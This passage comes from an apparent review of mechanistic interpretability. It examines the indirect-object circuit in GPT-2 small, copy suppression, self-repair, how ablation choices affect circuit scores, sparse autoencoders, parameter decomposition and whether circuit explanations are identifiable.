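The duplicate token heads attend to the first "John", and the induction heads attend to the word after it, which the previous token heads have marked as following "John". Both groups output information about the position of the first "John", and the S-inhibition heads move this information to the end of the sentence. There it enters the name movers' *queries*, the vectors that help determine which earlier positions those heads attend to. As a result, the name movers mostly skip "John" and copy "Mary".

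Wang and colleagues found these heads by using path patching to work backwards from the logits. They first identified the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those heads' queries, and so on. They also tested what each class of head does. When they simulated a name mover attending entirely to one name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

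The S-inhibition heads could be passing on which name to avoid, which position to avoid, or both. To separate these, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from sentences that changed the name, the position or both. The results roughly fitted

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}},$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Reversing the position alone took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". This is evidence about what information the heads carry, which goes beyond showing that they matter.

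Wang and colleagues also used their account to predict when the model would make mistakes. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They put an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away, so that both names occurred twice. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

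Wang and colleagues' account leaves out the MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first left the model performing well, but removing all of these MLPs made it unable to do the task. The circuit therefore depends on processing that they did not explain.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The 26 heads produced a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56 when everything else was mean-ablated, which is the often-quoted faithfulness of 87 per cent. A reduced circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others, came within 0.1 of the full model, so it is at least as good as the larger circuit by faithfulness alone.

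The completeness test only partly distinguished the two circuits. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or a whole class at a time, performance fell about equally in the 26-head circuit and the full model, but much more in the reduced circuit. They then searched for the worst case, adding heads to the removed set one at a time to widen the gap between circuit and model. The gap for the 26-head circuit reached up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference, and the reduced circuit did about as badly. One gap of this size is enough to fail the test. The sets that produced these gaps mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them.

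To test minimality, "Interpretability in the Wild" found, for each head, a situation in which it changed the result by at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference. This rules out heads with no effect, but the threshold is low, and some heads only just met it.

### From negative name movers to copy suppression

The two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10 (layer and head number, both counted from zero), lower the logit of the correct name. Wang and colleagues speculated that this helps the model hedge, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it suppresses words of all kinds in the same way.

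When the model is about to repeat a word from earlier in the text, head 10.7 makes the repetition less likely. McDougall and colleagues call this *copy suppression*. In their example, "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

Part of the evidence comes directly from the head's weights. For 84.7 per cent of tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit is among the ten that the head lowers most when it attends to that token. For 95.7 per cent, the weights that control attention match a predicted token more strongly with an earlier copy of itself than with any other token.

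To estimate how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position they kept its output only from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowers each token's own logit. They measured the change in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, and defined

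$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{\bar D_{\text{head mean-ablated}}}.$$

On average, copy suppression explained 76.9 per cent of the head's direct effect on the output. The share was 88.1 per cent in the 1 per cent of cases where ablating the head mattered most. The direct effect accounts for most of the head's effect on the accuracy of the model's predictions. McDougall and colleagues do not explain exactly when the head suppresses a word, or how strongly.

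The effect that Wang and colleagues measured in 2022 when they ablated the head fits this account. The name movers predict "Mary", which appears earlier in the sentence, so the head suppresses it. But "negative name mover" describes only what the head does on prompts where the predicted word is always a name, much as "Donkey Kong transistor" describes only what a transistor does in one game. Hedging may still explain why such heads form, since McDougall and colleagues list reducing overconfidence as one of three possible reasons.

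### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads compensated. The ablation alone therefore understates the name movers' importance. Wang and colleagues knew this because they had already measured the heads' direct effects by path patching, which stops other heads from responding. They found the compensating heads by repeating that measurement after the ablation.

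They called eight of these heads backup name movers, choosing heads that were above an arbitrary cut-off and did not already belong to another class. Only four closely resemble name movers. Of the other four, two attend to both names equally, one prefers the first "John" and one prefers the second. The eight heads are grouped by their response to an ablation and do not share a function in the normal run.

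McDougall and colleagues traced 39 per cent of the compensation to the two negative heads. With the name movers gone, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so those heads have less to suppress. The backup heads, by contrast, attend more to a name when the name movers are missing than when the name movers are copying it.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found this kind of compensation, called *self-repair*, in many models on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct word, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the remaining 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

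Part of the compensation for an ablated head involves no other head or neuron. Ablating a head usually shrinks the residual stream, and the final layer normalisation divides the stream by its size, so the remaining contributions grow. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, and treat the figure as a rough guide. They also report that the backup name movers sometimes move names on ordinary text with nothing ablated. The backup heads also move names when given the input that the name movers normally receive. They may therefore be name movers that are usually inactive because earlier heads have already moved the name.

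Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. However, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that layers compensate for one another even in models trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, and that the mechanism is already at work before anyone ablates anything. They vary the signal from an important component gradually, on a scale $\lambda$ that runs from 1 (its normal value) through 0 (neutral between the two answers) to −1 (its value on a prompt with the opposite answer). A backup that switches on after damage should stay flat at first and then rise. Instead, they found that the contribution of a later part $r$ roughly follows a straight line:

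$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the part is a *counterweight*. Its contribution falls when the upstream signal is strong and rises when it is weak, whether or not an ablation weakened it. In four larger models judging statements true or false, 68 of 81 parts had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights.

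The evidence for a straight line is good but not decisive. Ahmad and colleagues checked their lines at intermediate values of $\lambda$ that they had not used for fitting, which is a better test of smoothness than of straightness, and three of the ten heads did not fit. But if Ahmad and colleagues are right, an ablation does not recruit these heads, and "backup" is a misleading name for them.

Self-repair does less harm when researchers are finding a circuit than when they are describing its parts. Rushing and Nanda point out that finding a circuit only requires deciding whether each component belongs. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial self-repair seldom changes the decision. They add that repair can be complete on narrow sets of prompts, and that uneven repair can cause borderline components to be wrongly included or excluded. The 5 per cent result shows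 that repair can be nearly complete on this task.

### How the score depends on the ablation

Wang and colleagues obtained the 87 per cent by mean-ablating whole heads, treating each word position separately, and computing the means from about seven sentences per template. Miller and colleagues changed these choices and scored the same circuit again.

| Change to the method | Faithfulness score |
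|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole heads | Higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of means | Lower |
| Stop distinguishing between word positions | Lower |
| Compute the means from more sentences | Higher |
| Average the percentages instead of the logit differences | Higher |

Even the last change can determine whether a circuit scores below or above the full model. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 80 per cent, while averaging the percentages for each prompt, 50 and 200, gives 125 per cent.

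Ablating connections matters most for the original hypothesis, because Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections. When Miller and colleagues did this and kept the word positions separate, the median score was well over 100 per cent, so the circuit alone typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores also varied greatly between prompts, even with the method fixed. An average near 100 per cent is therefore poor evidence that the circuit computes the answer as the model does, because large errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

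Some of this variation is legitimate, because different ablations measure different things. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program, which computes the proportion of characters so far that are x's. One connection in it carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with its value from another input therefore changes nothing, which places it outside the circuit, while replacing the value with zeros destroys the information, which places it inside. Three automatic search methods perfectly recovered the circuit defined by the first kind of ablation. They had appeared to make mistakes only because earlier researchers had scored them against the circuit defined by zero ablation.

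The same applies to the indirect-object circuit. With zero ablation, the circuit would also have to include whatever determines that a name should come next, while mean ablation leaves that information in place. But this defence does not cover the number of sentences averaged or the order of averaging, since changing either does not change the question about the model. Miller and colleagues also suggest that another method might have led Wang and colleagues to a different circuit and a different algorithm. Establishing that would require repeating the search, because rescoring one finished circuit cannot show what else the search would have found.

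### Repeating the search 15,840 times

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, repeated the search on GPT-2 small and the same task to measure how much the choice of settings matters in practice. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Mahale argues that a circuit could serve this purpose only if a second competent analyst, using the same software with different reasonable settings, would produce a compatible account. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, had already called for auditing guidelines, because people who might use interpretability findings in areas such as medicine cannot certify them. Earlier theoretical work had shown that more than one circuit can meet the usual criteria.

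Mahale pre-registered the analysis and the thresholds before the main run. The plan combined seven search objectives, seven ways of ablating, four kinds of corrupted prompt (for the five ablations that use one), four metrics, three thresholds for circuit size, two prompt variants and five random seeds. Every option came from a published implementation. This gave 18,480 specifications, but one search objective crashed because of a software error, leaving 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit passed the threshold rule, so 7,561 yielded a claim.

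A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement. It said whether the behaviour lies mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. Mahale then compared every pair of specifications in two ways. For the circuits themselves, the measure was the number of edges in both divided by the number in either:

$$J = \frac{|C_i \cap C_j|}{|C_i \cup C_j|}.$$

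The median overlap was 4 per cent. The statements differed in 73.2 per cent of pairs, far above the 20 per cent threshold for instability that Mahale had set in advance. The most common statement (41.1 per cent of the total) was that the behaviour is located in early layers and the circuit is distributed. The next most common (28.5 per cent) was that the behaviour is located in late layers and the circuit is sparse. Mahale regards the two as contradictory.

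The median overlap partly reflects differences in circuit size. About a third of the circuits had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one overlaps with it by only 0.1 per cent, and pairs of these two sizes make up 18 per cent of all pairs. Also, the early and late statements may not always conflict. The heads that Wang and colleagues identified run from the first layer to the last, so a short list of connections could be near the output while a longer list from the same mechanism includes many early ones.

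Because circuit size was distorting the results, Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, which reduced the disagreement to 27.5 per cent. Removing size from the statement as well reduced it to 27.1 per cent, still above the threshold. That average covers circuits of 5,000 edges or more, which all gave the same statement, and smaller circuits, where between 34 and 58 per cent of pairs disagreed at each size. Random circuits matched for size disagreed more often overall, in 42.3 per cent of pairs, so the search finds something real about the network.

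No single setting accounted for the disagreement. The choice of metric had the most influence, and requiring everyone to use the same one reduced the disagreement from 73.2 to 59.4 per cent. Fixing the random seed made almost no difference.

To test whether circuits that look different do the same thing, Mahale compared which prompts each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on about 60 per cent of prompts, almost exactly the agreement expected by chance given their accuracy (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). The result is less informative for the small circuits. Accuracy rose with size from 51 to 95 per cent, and 51 per cent is close to guessing between two names. Circuits that barely perform the task would not be expected to agree, and few researchers would offer one as an explanation of it. But agreement was also close to chance among the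 large, accurate circuits, which means they made different mistakes.

The pool of circuits was also unbalanced. One metric supplied 52 per cent of them, because the threshold rule rejected almost none under that metric but 63 to 78 per cent under the other three. Mahale worked alone, on one model and one task, and had planned but not yet run a replication on a second model. All the searches used one software library and used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, whereas Wang and colleagues combined patching with attention patterns and experiments designed for each class of head. Mahale's results are strong evidence against treating the output of an automatic search as an explanation, but they do not show whether two teams using Wang and colleagues' methods would disagree as often.

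Some of the variation comes from the networks rather than the analysts. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads whose outputs, when replaced with those from another prompt, reliably transfer that prompt's answer. This set has three heads in GPT-2 small but two in each of five models with the same architecture, which differ from one another only in their random seed. All six models are at least 98.9 per cent accurate. With a stricter standard for "reliably", some of the five also need three heads.

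He and colleagues also give a statistical procedure for certifying such claims at a chosen error rate, and certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited in larger models. Analysts who agree on the prompts, the intervention and the threshold can therefore determine how many heads carry the answer. But "circuit" has a weaker meaning here than it did for Wang and colleagues, because a set of heads can carry the answer without including the heads that determine which name to give.

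## Heads, directions, features or weights as the parts of a circuit

The indirect-object circuit is a graph of attention heads because Wang and colleagues chose heads as its nodes. Other researchers have since built explanations from directions inside a head, from features that a second model learns, and from pieces of the weights. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys these options and calls the parts *mediators* because the input's effect on the output passes through them.

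### Grain, bottlenecks and learned parts

According to Mueller and colleagues, a good mediator uses as little of the network as possible, covers a wide range of inputs, captures the behaviour of interest and little else, and stays faithful to the original model. These aims conflict. Coarse parts tend to apply widely but do too many things, while fine parts are more specific but harder to find.

| Part | Number in GPT-2 small | Where it comes from | Main difficulty |
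|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 12 | The network | Carries everything at once |
| Attention head | 144 | The network | Usually does several jobs |
| Neuron | 36,864 | The network | Often responds to unrelated things |
| Set of neurons | About $2^{36{,}864}$ | The network | Too many to test |
| Direction in activation space | Infinitely many | A separate fitting procedure | May not be what the network uses |

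The output of a whole layer is a *causal bottleneck*: everything the network has computed from the input must pass through it. Patching a layer's entire output is therefore as uninformative as patching the final residual stream. A single head is not a bottleneck, because the residual stream carries information around it. Patching a head can therefore at least distinguish it from other heads.

Heads and neurons are *native* parts, which exist in the network before anyone studies it. A direction is a weighted sum of neuron activations,

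$$d = \alpha h_i + \beta h_j + \dots + b,$$

and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are not in the network. Someone has to fit them, so the result can depend on the data, the settings and the random starting point. Mueller and colleagues count native parts as faithful by definition, but this guarantees only that the part exists. It does not guarantee that the computation divides there.

The architecture singles out the neurons inside an MLP, but not the coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating the stream's coordinates, and the weights that read from it and write to it to match, leaves every output unchanged (apart from some details of normalisation), so the individual coordinates are arbitrary. Rotating the neurons in the same way would change the outputs, because the network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Even so, many neurons are *polysemantic*, which means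 that they respond to several unrelated concepts. A neuron might respond to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, for example.

### Several functions inside one head

Heads can be polysemantic too. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked inside head 9.6 of GPT-2 small, one of the three name movers in the indirect-object circuit. Two matrices determine what a head does. One compares positions to set the attention weights, and the other determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique in linear algebra, writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

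$$M = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top.$$

In the copying matrix, each piece measures how far the input points along $u_k$, multiplies this by the strength $\sigma_k$, and writes the product along $v_k$. The $u_k$ are orthogonal to one another, and so are the $v_k$. Each matrix in a GPT-2 small head has 64 or 65 such pieces.

To find the pieces that matter for a task, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi multiplied each one by a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1 and trained the masks to minimise

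$$\mathrm{KL}\big[p \,\|\, p_{\mathcal M}\big] + \lambda \sum_k m_k.$$

The first term penalises predictions $p_{\mathcal M}$ that differ from the full model's predictions $p$, and the second penalises keeping pieces. On the indirect-object task, the masks kept about 9 per cent of the pieces across the model, and accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.70. On two other tasks, the masks removed over 95 per cent of the pieces. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi say this had minimal impact, but the exact-match score was only 0.33 on one of these tasks, in which the model must continue with a larger number.

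They then examined the pieces of head 9.6 with high mask values and described three functions:

- The seventh piece separates names from actions. In a sentence about Jerry and Mary, it gave "Jerry" +2.87 and "Mary" +2.78, but "went" −4.33 and "gave" −4.17.
- The twenty-eighth piece responds to names, often more strongly at the first mention. "Kevin" scored 5.22 the first time and 2.07 the second.
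- The first piece responds at least twenty times as strongly to the first token of a text as to any other. Similar pieces appear in other heads, whatever the task.

If these descriptions are right, "name mover" is a label for the combined effect of several operations. The evidence for the descriptions is weaker than the evidence for the head's overall role, because they come from reading activations. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi acknowledge that they have not yet established what each direction contributes causally. The seventh and twenty-eighth directions both pick out names, so they could be two parts of one operation.

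Singular value decomposition also treats the parts as orthogonal directions, whether or not the network's functions are arranged that way. If a head performs two functions that read from overlapping directions, the decomposition will mix them. It analyzes the weights of one matrix at a time and doesn't consider which inputs the network receives.

### Circuits made of learned features

Sparse autoencoders do not require directions to be at right angles. Researchers developed them for language models in response to *superposition*, the hypothesis that a vector of $n$ numbers can represent many more than $n$ concepts as overlapping directions if only a few are present at once. Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since each neuron would overlap with many of these directions. Features that match the directions should then be more specific and easier to understand than neurons.

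An SAE first computes how active each feature is, then uses these activities to rebuild the activation vector $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W^{\text{dec}} f(x) + b^{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W^{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2$ plus a penalty on using many features at once.

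In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) built circuits from such features. They write each activation as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b^{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon(x),$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The sum equals the original activation exactly, so the network still runs as before. Every feature becomes a node, and so does every error term. Gradients then give a quick estimate of how much patching each node would change the output, and the circuit keeps the nodes and connections whose estimated effects exceed a threshold.

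If a circuit reproduces the model's answer only when its error nodes are included, its interpreted features are not sufficient, and part of the computation runs through vectors that nobody has explained. Without the error nodes, a researcher could not tell whether the circuit failed because she had chosen the wrong features or because the SAE had lost information.

In the first version of their survey, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) cite a comparison by Marks and colleagues in which ablating features was much more effective than ablating neurons. They also warn that an SAE's features may capture patterns the network doesn't use, because the SAE learns to reconstruct activations. Interventions can identify which features matter for a task, but only among those in the dictionary.

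### Do larger dictionaries settle on one set?

Anyone who trains an SAE must choose how many features it has. One feature in a small SAE can become several in a larger one, which researchers call *feature splitting*. For example, a feature for base64 (a way of encoding data as text) split into three, for letters, digits and encoded text. Splitting would be harmless if larger SAEs eventually settled on a final set of features, and some researchers had conjectured that a large enough SAE would find the network's true features.

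Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique (there are no alternative versions of it), complete (it includes every necessary feature) and atomic (none of its features can be divided further). They used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, and two trained on a larger model, Gemma 2 2B.

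Their first experiment, *SAE stitching*, tested completeness. They inserted a feature from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the smaller SAE lacked that information, and the feature is *novel*. If the error rises, the combined SAE is probably representing the same information twice, so they replaced the feature's counterparts in the smaller SAE with it. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified features by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For GPT-2 small, they counted a feature as novel if its similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

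In the 1,536-feature SAE, 657 features fell below this threshold when compared with the 768-feature SAE. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. When this feature was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.589 higher than when it was inactive, compared with 0.293 higher for the larger SAE. Leask and colleagues also moved in steps from 768 features to 12,288, first adding the next SAE's novel features and then swapping the overlapping ones. Both kinds of change reduced the error on average.

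The similarity threshold is a rule of thumb and will misclassify some features, but the smaller SAEs clearly miss information. There is also little sign of a size beyond which adding features stops reducing the error. It fell from 2.72 with 768 features to 1.14 with 98,304, and the last doubling reduced it from 1.21 to 1.14.

The swaps raised doubts about atomicity, because some features in the larger SAE each resembled several features in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues use an example with three colours and three shapes to explain how this could happen. A small SAE can represent a blue square with two of its six features, "blue" and "square". A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with just one. The nine features add no information, but the penalty on active features favours them. Training can therefore reward an SAE for combining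 concepts that the network represents separately.

To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. This *meta-SAE* had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. One for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of the parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right original feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance.

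The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the closest ones from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. This supports their view that many features in large SAEs are combinations of features in smaller ones.

The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and the rest could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The network can also use a direction as a single unit even when that direction is the sum of several interpretable ones. The experiments show that SAEs of different sizes give different and divisible units, which refutes the conjecture about SAEs. They do not show that the network has no canonical units, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether it does. They recommend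 trying several sizes and choosing one to suit the task, but they give no rule for choosing.

### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from a network's weights, which carry out the computation, rather than its activations, which are the intermediate results. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first method of this kind and tested it on three toy models. The method needed a lot of memory because each component was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) proposed a less computationally demanding version. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a small but complete language model.

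They write each weight matrix as

$$W = \Delta + \sum_c U_c V_c^\top,$$

where $\Delta$ is a remainder that training keeps small. Each *subcomponent* $U_c V_c^\top$ reads one direction and writes another, like the pieces of head 9.6. Here, however, the directions need not be at right angles, and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. Training chooses them for their effect on the network's final output, so the inputs and later layers help to determine how the matrix divides.

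At each token, an auxiliary network predicts an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent. The training procedure then scales each subcomponent by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays fully on, while one with importance 0 can be scaled anywhere from fully off to fully on. The output should barely change, whichever values of $m_c$ the procedure picks. The procedure tries random values and also uses an optimiser to search for the values that change the output most. Other terms in the objective reward low importances and penalise subcomponents that are important too often.

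A test that allows every combination of ablations is much stricter than Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test, which turns off all the unimportant parts together. Suppose that subcomponent A adds 3 to a logit and B subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so both would be discarded under the weaker test. Removing either one alone changes the logit by 3, so both are kept under the stricter test.

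Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which someone builds a separate component for every training text to reproduce the model's output on that text. Turning on only the matching component gives perfect results, but the decomposition is just a lookup table. The flaw appears when the other components can also be partly on, because they then corrupt the output. An SAE-style split of one general mechanism into many narrow ones should fail for the same reason.

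Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents were used, and an average of 205 were important at any one token. To test for feature splitting, they varied the number available from half to four times the original. By a slightly different count, between 6,500 and 7,000 were used each time. With transcoders, which are sparse replacements for a layer, the number used grew almost in proportion to the number available. A stable count is good evidence against unlimited splitting, although two decompositions of the same size could still consist of different parts.

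The decomposition was less successful at reconstructing the original model, which had a prediction loss of 2.71. All the subcomponents together gave a loss of 2.72, but keeping only those with an importance above zero raised it to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. The decomposition also withstood only brief searches for damaging ablations. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness may not be desirable, but a divergence of 25 means that some supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter a great deal in combination.

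With each method's standard training, parameter decomposition predicted text better than transcoders for a given number of active parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched the objectives, it was no longer consistently better, but it avoided the transcoders' tendency to overfit to the objective used in training.

The most direct challenge to treating heads as the parts of a circuit comes from the model's second layer (layer 1 in Bushnaq and colleagues' numbering). One of its heads attends mostly to the previous token, and researchers would normally call it a previous-token head. But other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens, and a single pair of subcomponents contributes to this behaviour in several of them. Removing the member of the pair in the query matrix greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query subcomponents had little effect. A head can therefore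 be too small a unit, because one function in this model extends across several heads. It can also be too large, since head 9.6 in GPT-2 small appears to combine several functions.

Even with better parts, the circuit researchers find depends on how they ablate the rest of the model. For the prompt "< u , v", Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents that make the model predict a closing bracket. When they scaled each subcomponent exactly by its importance, 14 were enough. That circuit failed completely under adversarial ablation, which required a much larger circuit. Even for the simpler prediction after "u", the adversarial circuit needed 162 subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues regard the 14 as a guide to the main pathways but a very incomplete account of the computation.

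Bushnaq and colleagues' circuits show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but not the function that connects them. The researchers describe their explanations as incomplete because nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

### What counts as simple

The original weights alone do not determine how to divide them into components. The whole network, treated as one component that is always important, satisfies the ablation requirement. Bushnaq and colleagues rule this out by requiring components to be simple, so they have to choose a definition of simplicity.

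Bushnaq and colleagues limit each subcomponent to reading from one direction and writing to one direction. A mechanism that needs two dimensions must therefore appear as at least two subcomponents, which researchers then have to regroup. The team developed a clustering method for this but rarely used it, because the subcomponents usually seemed interpretable on their own.

The limit also allows one subcomponent to serve unrelated computations. In some decompositions, a subcomponent appeared to serve two, depending on whether its input was strongly positive or strongly negative. The penalty on frequent use addresses this. The more often a subcomponent is important, the larger the penalty for each use, which encourages training to split a frequently used subcomponent into several specialised ones. The ablation requirement discourages excessive splitting, and the balance between the two depends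 partly on how researchers weight the five terms of the objective.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident that their measure of simplicity is the best one. They report finding no splitting in any model they have decomposed, despite extensive changes to the settings, so the results are not simply an artefact of one choice, though the exact boundaries between subcomponents may be. Like an SAE with its sparsity penalty, parameter decomposition relies on an assumption about what makes an explanation simple. Its advantage is that every combination of subcomponents is a possible set of weights for the original network, whereas a learned replacement can compute things that the original could not.

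### Whether each question has its own unit

Mueller and colleagues (2024) recommend different units for different goals. Someone who wants to explain a behaviour and has no hypothesis should start with fine-grained learned directions. Someone testing a specific hypothesis may need a subspace of several dimensions, fitted to a variable in that hypothesis. Heads or whole layers may be enough for someone who only wants to locate or change a behaviour.

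An experiment by Bushnaq and colleagues supports treating control as a separate goal. They edited one subcomponent so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same success with fewer side effects, even though they had chosen a task that suited their method. An engineer with enough labelled examples would not have needed to find the subcomponent.

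This reply does not help when two researchers ask the same question but divide the network differently. Sometimes their accounts don't conflict. Head 9.6, for example, is the sum of its singular pieces, so an account of the head can be a summary of an account of the pieces. The previous-token case is harder. Both divisions add up to the same weights, but neither is a summary of the other, because each head contains slices of many subcomponents and each subcomponent has slices in many heads.

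They can still make different predictions. If the subcomponents are the real units, further training that weakens attention to recent tokens should tend to weaken it in several heads together, whereas if the heads are, it should often change in one head and not in the others. Similarly, a researcher could remove only the "Germany" part of the Einstein feature and see whether the model gets Einstein's nationality wrong but still connects him with physics. If later layers use the direction as a whole, the damage should be less selective.

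If one set of units is privileged, searches with different dictionary sizes, random seeds and reasonable measures of simplicity should also find that same set. SAEs fail this test when the dictionary size changes. Even if the searches agreed, they could all rest on the same mistaken assumption. Toy models provide a check because their mechanisms are known, and Bushnaq and colleagues report that parameter decomposition can recover such mechanisms. But they also point out that applying the idea to ordinary networks requires accepting that those networks have true mechanisms to find.

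Cases that were not used to fit the units provide better evidence. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos et al., 2026) examines how networks represent who did what. Adding one vector per word gives the same result for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". To distinguish them, a network could have separate features for "cats as subject" and "cats as object", or it could combine a reusable vector for the word with one for its role. McCoy and colleagues fitted the second scheme to sentences that included "scientist" but never as the subject, and it then worked on sentences where "scientist" was the subject. Separate features fitted to the same sentences would have included none for "scientist as subject". The result favours words and roles over whole combinations as the units, but it does not rule out other ways of combining the two.

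## Several different circuits for one behaviour

Even when researchers agree on the parts of a network, they may find several circuits that explain one behaviour equally well. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if data of a given kind could, in principle, determine its value uniquely. Similarly, a circuit explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence and meets the criteria in use. If several explanations do, more evidence of the same kind will not help, because they will all fit that too.

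### Two pathways to one answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a very small example. (The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish.) A network receives an input X, which is either 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy it, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \lor B.$$

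There are four candidate circuits: neither part, A alone, B alone, or both. To test one, a researcher sets every part outside it to zero and checks whether the output still equals X. Testing {A} sets B to zero, so Y equals A, which equals X. The circuit {B} works for the same reason, and {A, B} leaves the network unchanged. All three reproduce the behaviour perfectly. Only the empty circuit fails, because it outputs 0 when X is 1.

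Choosing the smallest circuit rules out {A, B}, the only candidate that describes the whole network, and leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no criterion that treats them alike can break the tie, including simplicity and the other explanatory virtues on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's scorecard.

Interventions on single parts settle the matter. The table gives the output of the full network and the output that each circuit predicts.

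| Intervention | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

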